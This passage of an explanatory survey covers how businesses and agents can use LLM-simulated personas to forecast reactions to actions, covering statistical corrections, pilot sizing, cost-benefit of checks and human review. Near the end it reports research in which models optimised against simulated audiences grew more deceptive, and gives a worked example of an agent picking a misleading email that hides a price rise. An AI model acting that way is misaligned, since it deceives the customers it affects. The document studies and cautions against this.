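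That figure comes from artificial data in which the predictions had correlations of about 0.77 and 0.64 with the real answers under the two versions. With a correlation of 0.2, the same plan would be equivalent to hiring about 1,010 real people, and the business could have hired 1,000 for the same $5,000 without any simulation. Van Loon and Kanopka suggest as a rough guide that a correlation above 0.3 gives a modest gain and one above 0.7 a large gain.

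If the agent trusts the simulation only to predict which draft will win, it can still use that prediction. Benomar and colleagues describe a test that requires less evidence for the predicted winner and more for the other draft, while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. At a medium setting, it has at least 75% of the power of a test for the predicted direction alone if the prediction is right, and at least half the power of an ordinary test if it is wrong. The test helped with films, where the predictions were accurate, but could do worse than an ordinary test with jokes, where they were noisy.

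### How large a pilot should be

A pilot is a small trial with real people before the full launch. It costs money, but so does a wrong decision, and Persson and colleagues balance the two:

total cost = n × cost per person + cost of a wrong decision × P(the estimate is off by more than κ)

Here n is the number of people in the pilot and κ is the smallest error that matters. Suppose the agent's forecasts of the difference in cancellations between two drafts have typically been wrong by 2 percentage points, and errors above 1 point matter. Each customer in the pilot costs $1 in staff time and delay. The real cancellation rates are 6% and 4%, and the agent combines its forecast with the pilot result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

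| Customers in the pilot | Chance of an error above 1 point | Total cost if a wrong decision costs $20,000 | Total cost if it costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | $12,300 | $1,200 |
| 1,000 | 38% | $8,600 | $1,800 |
| 2,000 | 25% | $7,100 | $2,500 |
| 4,000 | 12% | $6,500 | $4,200 |
| 8,000 | 3% | $8,700 | $8,100 |

When a mistake costs $20,000, the best of these options is to send the drafts to 4,000 customers first, a fifth of the customer base, but skipping the pilot is better when a mistake costs $2,000. The formula probably makes pilots somewhat too large because it counts every big error as a wrong decision, including errors that only exaggerate the better draft's lead and may do no damage.

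The calculation also requires knowing how wrong the agent's forecasts usually are. For an unfamiliar kind of action, the 2-point figure would be a guess, which is a reason to run a larger pilot.

A pilot can also show whether simulated participants are worth including in the main experiment. In their guide, van Loon and Kanopka suggest starting with 100 real people and 200 simulated ones. That is enough to recognise a very good simulation, but a measured correlation of 0.2 among 100 people is consistent with a true value from about 0 to 0.4.

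### Using personas to compare methods

Developers sometimes want to compare methods, such as two programs that write marketing emails and improve them using feedback. Normally they would need a field test for every round of feedback. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing the people with personas is equivalent, from the programs' point of view, to moving the test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold:

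- Each program sees only the overall score, and not the individual responses.
- The score depends only on the email, and not on which program wrote it.

The proof doesn't require the personas' scores to match people's scores, just as it wouldn't require scores in Jakarta to match those in New York. It therefore guarantees that programs are compared fairly when personas are the audience, but the winning program may still lose with real customers. For example, personas might prefer text that sounds as if a model wrote it. That preference wouldn't break either condition, because it is a response to the email itself, but it would reward programs for writing in a style that customers may not like.

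Kang also calculates how many personas such a contest needs. If two emails differ by Δ in average score, individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the acceptable chance of ranking the two wrongly is δ, then a sufficient number is:

L = (4σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

With σ = 1, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 300 independently drawn personas. Halving the difference Δ to 0.1 raises the number to about 1,200.

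### When the action is new

Prediction-powered inference and mixed experiments use people's reactions to the new action, so they remain valid however unusual that action is. The surrogate method can rely entirely on reactions to old actions, which avoids collecting new ones, but it then has to assume that the relation between simulated and real reactions still holds for the new action.

Persson and colleagues offer a partial check of surrogacy. If it holds for past actions, the corrected forecasts should match the real average for each version that people saw. The researchers fitted the corrections to the earliest 80% of the Upworthy tests and applied them to the latest 20%. The straight-line correction failed, missing the average click rate by 3.8 standard errors, while the two more flexible corrections passed.

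The check can reveal a bad correction, but passing it doesn't show that a correction will work for something new. The latest Upworthy tests made the same comparison as the earliest ones, between question headlines and other headlines. Persson and colleagues expect surrogacy to be more plausible for a model retrained on the company's own experiments, but mainly when the new action resembles the old ones.

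Suppose the subscription business has learned from 40 past emails how simulated cancellations relate to real ones, and now wants to replace its monthly price with a charge for each use. Real customers might leave because they can't predict their bills, while most simulated customers stay because they calculate that they would pay less. None of the 40 emails involved unpredictable bills, so the old relation could pass every check on past data and still be badly wrong about this change. To find out, the business has to offer the new plan to some real customers. It can then use their reactions to correct the forecast for everyone else.

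## Deciding whether the check is worth running

Simulations, corrections and pilots all take time or money, and the business could send its email without any of them. A reaction check is worth running only if it leads to better actions, and few studies have directly tested whether it does.

### Does simulating first improve the action?

An early test with human judges dates from 2023, when Liu, Yen and colleagues, in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, described a system called Explore-Generate-Simulate. They gave GPT-4 a situation and a goal, such as a customer haggling with an artisan over a vase. The system then worked in three steps:

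1. Explore: the model wrote three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox one.
2. Generate: it wrote three messages for each piece of advice and each pair of pieces, which made 30 messages.
3. Simulate: it listed the people whose reactions mattered and weighted them by importance. It then played each of them, comparing the messages two at a time, and the message with the most weighted wins became the system's choice.

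The eight scenarios included an airline speaking after a plane crash, a barista hoping for a tip and a wife raising a problem with her husband. The researchers had 652 people in the UK rate how well the messages would achieve the goal, from 0 to 10. These are the averages over all eight scenarios, based on the scores in the paper and in its conference version, *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Large Language Models* (2025):

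| Message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's direct answer | 5.60 |
| One of the 30 messages, picked at random | 5.72 |
| GPT-4's answer after reasoning about the situation | 5.88 |
| The message that the simulated audiences chose | 6.42 |

The second and fourth rows come from the same 30 messages, so the simulation itself added 0.7 points. But it helped in only five scenarios. In the other three (haggling, writing a dating profile and telling a white lie on a date), its choice was slightly worse than a random one. In the haggling scenario, the simulated audience liked an offer to promote the artisan's work on social media in return for a discount, but real people rated messages with that offer lower on average (5.56) than those without it (6.20).

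The raters only imagined themselves in these situations, such as leaving a tip or buying a vase. The researchers also tried to predict real behaviour, using 500 pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment had far more upvotes. GPT-4 picked the more popular comment about 72% of the time when it played a Reddit user and 71% when it just reasoned about the post, so the persona added very little.

Later studies mostly replaced the human judges with other models. In *Social World Models*, Zhou and colleagues had agents predict how the other party, which was always GPT-4o, would take a remark before they made it. In difficult role-plays, this helped most combinations of agent and forecasting model, but some did no better or did worse.

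#### Agents that ignore or misread a simulator

An agent also has to know when to simulate and how to interpret the result. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of simulating an action before taking it. Four of the tasks were games, navigation and robot manipulation, with no people involved. The simulator for these was a copy of the task's environment, so its predictions were accurate.

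Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator. One did equally well, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one or two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in over 99% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of the same tasks and never in a second set of tasks, which were questions about pictures. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further.

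Some agents kept planning without making progress, and others misinterpreted the simulation results. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. In the picture tasks, a video generator produced the simulated scenes, and a wrong guess could lead to a plausible scene that seemed to support it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them, as the agent does with drafts A and B.

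Those models are now old, and training can help. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models to predict how a counterpart would respond to a planned move. The models' predictions improved by roughly 30 percentage points, and they negotiated better. Still, a business should probably set a fixed rule for when to run the check, since agents have been inconsistent about deciding for themselves.

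#### Few tests use real people's reactions

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, audited 113 works published since 1999 on agents that anticipate others. They looked for experiments in which a system or experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a forecast of that response. Only two works, one on an educational game and one on trust in robots, did all of this in their main experiment. None of the 25 papers on language models contained such an experiment.

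The audit covers a sample of the field, so it may have missed relevant studies. Hut and Masoero, for instance, compared forecasts with real customers' clicks, but the marketing tests were already over and no agent acted on the forecasts. Better forecasts also don't always lead to better actions. In the educational game, a model that predicted learners' responses more accurately led to a worse choice of what to show them.

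### The check has to be able to change the decision

Simulating people's reactions can help only if at least one possible result would make the agent send a different draft, wait or ask somebody. If the agent would send draft B whatever the simulation predicted, there is no point in running it, even if the forecast is perfect.

Here is an invented example. An agent writes individual messages to business clients, and 5% of them would cause $10,000 of harm, such as a lost contract. The check flags half of these harmful messages, but also 10% of the harmless ones. Each flag costs $200, because an employee has to rework the message, which makes it safe. Each run of the check costs $5. Per message, the sums are:

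- Harm prevented: 0.05 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $250
- Cost of flags: (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) × $200 = $24
- Cost of running the check: $5

The net gain is 250 − 24 − 5 = $221 per message. If the check catches only 5% of the harmful messages, it prevents $25 of harm and costs $24.50, so the gain is close to zero. This could easily happen if the simulated clients' objections have little to do with what angers real clients.

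The catch rate matters much more than the price of the simulation. Running the check for free would gain another $5 per message, while raising the catch rate from 50% to 60% would gain another $49.

The result also depends on how common harmful messages are. The table compares the check with having an employee rework every message for $200. Both columns show the gain over sending everything unchecked:

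| Harmful messages | Gain from the check | Gain from reworking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$20 | −$190 |
| 1% | $24 | −$100 |
| 2% | $73 | $0 |
| 5% | $221 | $300 |

With these costs, the check is the best option when between about 0.5% and 3.4% of messages are harmful. If harm is rarer, the false alarms cost more than the check saves. If harm is more common, having people rework every message is better, provided they have time. At 5%, the check is worth $221 compared with doing nothing, but reworking every message is worth more.

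False alarms take up staff time, and they can also lead the agent to give up something useful to avoid an imaginary problem. *CivWorldBench* (2026) describes a strategy game in which one model advised an agent to raise taxes for defence against an attack that never came, and the agent lost research. Another model detected that the agent had treated a possible loss as certain, and its advice saved two cities.

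#### Finding the real catch rate

The business can estimate both error rates by running the check on messages it has already sent, including those that caused trouble.

It can also test the forecasts as it works. Jiang and Wang propose an experiment for negotiations that would suit many messages. The agent writes two acceptable messages, records a forecast for each, and then sends one at random. Once the person has accepted or refused, it calculates:

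error = (forecast probability of acceptance − result)²

The error of a forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability of acceptance and the result, which is 1 if the person accepts and 0 if they refuse. A forecast of 80% therefore has an error of 0.04 if the person accepts and 0.64 if they refuse. The check's average error should be lower than that of a forecast that ignores which message the agent sent, and lower than that of a forecast that ignores the conversation and uses each message's average acceptance rate. If the check is no more accurate than the forecast that ignores the message, it doesn't help the agent choose between messages.

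### When passing the check makes things worse

Suppose 5% of messages are harmful and each harmful message sent costs the business $10,000. An employee used to read every message and caught 80% of the harmful ones, so the expected loss was 0.05 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $100 per message. To save time, the business now lets any message that passes the check go out unread. The check misses half of the harmful messages, so the expected loss rises to 0.05 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $250 per message.

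The same check gained $221 in the earlier example, but it does harm here because it replaces the employee's more effective review. Adding the costs of flags and of running the check brings the total to $279 per message. If the employee also sends back 10% of harmless messages for reworking, replacing the review saves money only when each reading costs more than about $150.

A pass is less reassuring than it sounds. Of every 100 messages, 88 pass the check and 2.5 of those are harmful, so a message that passes still has a 2.8% chance of being harmful, compared with 5% before the check.

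Keeping the human review doesn't fully solve the problem. If the employee still catches 80% of the harmful messages that pass, the expected loss falls to $50. But if they catch only 60% because knowing that a message has passed makes them less careful, the expected loss is back at $100, and the business has paid for a check that didn't reduce it. The employee could avoid this by reading the message before seeing the result. The benefit also shrinks if the employee and the model overlook the same things, as two models often do.

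### Cheaper or better ways to find out

Asking someone who would be affected is often the best alternative, especially when only one person would be. The AI Village agents could have asked for consent before sending their thank-you notes. Showing the price email to even one customer can reveal a common misunderstanding. If 30% of customers would misread the starting date, there is a 30% chance that the first one asked will misread it and an 83% chance that at least one of five will. But asking can give away the plan. For example, asking the purchasing manager how they would feel about a higher price starts the negotiation.

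Sending the email to 1% of customers first limits most of the damage to 200 people, and the business sees how they actually react instead of relying on a model's prediction. If a problem affects 2% of customers, there is a 98% chance that it affects at least one of these 200. But the trial can't stop news from spreading, and one of the 200 could post the new price before the other 19,800 have heard about it.

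Making an action reversible can be worth more than predicting its effects. The business can't unsend an email, but it could let any customer return to the old price within 60 days. In the client message example, suppose a similar promise reduces the harm from $10,000 to $1,000. The expected loss falls by $450 per message, about twice what the check gained. The check would then prevent only $25 of expected harm per message and cost $29, so the business should stop running it.

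Waiting makes sense only if better information will arrive soon. If draft B would raise revenue by $30,400 a month, each day of delay costs about $1,000. A week's wait, which costs about $7,000, is reasonable if a competitor is about to announce its prices and they could change a decision worth much more than that.

These options have drawbacks that a simulation avoids. Hut and Masoero point out that each live test takes weeks and engineering work, and may show customers a worse version. Simulation is most attractive when there are dozens of drafts and the business can test only two or three on people.

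### Choosing by stakes, reversibility, novelty and data

The table gives a starting point. Human data means records of how people reacted to similar actions.

| Stakes | Reversible? | New kind of action? | Human data | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Either | Any | Act and watch what happens. Skip the check unless it costs almost nothing. |
| Low | No | No | Some | Run the check if its measured catch rate justifies the cost, and act if it passes. |
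| Low | No | Yes | Little | Use the check to look for mistakes, then ask an affected person. |
| High | Yes | No | Plenty | Correct the forecast with past data, then start with a small group. |
| High | Yes | Yes | Little | Use the check to improve the plan, then start with a small group. |
| High | No | No | Plenty | Use the check to raise warnings, and let a person decide. |
| High | No | Yes | Little | Ask affected people and look for a reversible version. Wait if neither is possible. |

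The price email mostly belongs in the fourth row, because the business has raised prices before and can offer customers their old price back. Replacing the monthly price with a charge for each use belongs in the fifth row. A threat to a supplier is harder to reverse, since the supplier will remember it.

An action can also move to a different row when the agent repeats it. One message to a stranger may be harmless, but hundreds are spam, so the stakes should reflect everything the agent plans to send.

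### May a favourable simulation clear an action?

One view is that a simulation may stop an action or refer it to a person, but should never approve one. The main argument is that the business can check a warning, such as the one about the old promise of a fixed price, whereas a favourable result gives it nothing comparable to look up. A favourable result could also mean only that the personas were too agreeable or that the model shares the agent's blind spot. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) similarly uses simulated participants' reasoning to check whether they interpret a study's questions as intended before real participants see them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) is similarly cautious about simulations that guide governments.

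The opposing argument is that a check that only raises warnings still approves, in practice, every action it doesn't flag. If an agent sends 10,000 messages a day and people read only the flagged ones, the rest go out because the simulation found nothing wrong. It would be more honest to call this approval and measure how often it is mistaken. Requiring a person to approve everything would make many useful agents too expensive, and tired reviewers might approve almost everything anyway.

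Warnings can also do harm that nobody notices. Hut and Masoero warn that if companies use simulations to decide which changes to test, they may discard changes that would have helped customers whom the model represents badly, such as infrequent users. The companies would never learn of the mistake, because they would never test those changes. In Hut and Masoero's own tests, it was unclear whether the simulation could identify the worse version.

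The first view is more convincing for serious harm, because showing that a pass is reliable takes so much data. For the business to be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than 5% of harmful messages, the check would have to catch every one of at least 59 known harmful messages in a test. Few businesses have that many serious mistakes on record, and passing the test would still be little evidence of how well the check handles a new kind of message.

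The second view seems right for low-stakes or reversible actions. A business can let a routine reminder go out once it passes the check, if it has tested the check on similar reminders and keeps counting complaints. It should also have a person review a random sample of passed messages, because otherwise it will learn about the check's false alarms but not about most of its misses.

When a person makes the decision, the simulation can still inform it. He and Lim caution that comparing many possible futures is tiring, and recommend showing the person only those that reveal a real risk or trade-off.

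### The same tool can optimise manipulation

An agent that can predict which email will upset people can also predict which one will mislead them most profitably. Suppose it writes a draft C, which mentions the new price only in the last line of a long message about new features. Few simulated customers notice the price, so the agent predicts that only 2% will cancel. Revenue would then be $235,200 a month, compared with $230,400 for draft B. A check that scores only revenue would recommend the deceptive email.

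El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that language models optimised to win over simulated audiences also became more deceptive. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Because deception can be an effective way to raise the score, optimisation can produce it without anyone intending to manipulate people.

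People with bad intentions could use the same methods. Liu, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that their system could improve phishing emails, and *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) warns that its method for profiling users could help someone tailor disinformation to particular groups.

One reply is that tailoring adds less than people fear. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites research in which messages tailored to particular people had mixed advantages over generic messages that were already persuasive. This weakens the case against personalised simulation, but it doesn't affect El and Zou's result, which doesn't depend on targeting individuals. Another reply is that models increasingly refuse malicious requests. That may stop some phishing, but draft C looks like ordinary marketing, so a model is unlikely to refuse to forecast reactions to it.

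A better reply is that the outcome depends on what the agent optimises. The business can rule out misleading drafts before it simulates anything. It can also ask each simulated customer, after they have read the email, what they will pay next month and from what date, and reject a draft if many of them answer incorrectly. Draft C would probably fail this test. A simulated customer may read the last line more carefully than a real one, so a person should also check that the winning draft makes the price and date clear.

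Using the check only to find problems also makes the agent less likely to deceive people. An agent that writes one honest email and fixes the sentences that confuse readers has far fewer chances to find a manipulative trick than one that tries 500 versions and keeps the most profitable.

Pham and colleagues say that anyone who uses such forecasts with people should disclose that an AI agent is taking part, obtain consent, and give the agent goals that include the other side's interests. They add that their system's filters, which remove actions with high predicted costs, are not safety mechanisms. *HumanLLM* (2026), which trains models to imitate human thinking, including its biases, advises against using its models at all where one side has much more power, such as in automated negotiation, political messaging and customer manipulation. A company that follows this advice could still use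 such a simulator for research, but not to decide how to push the purchasing manager towards a higher price.
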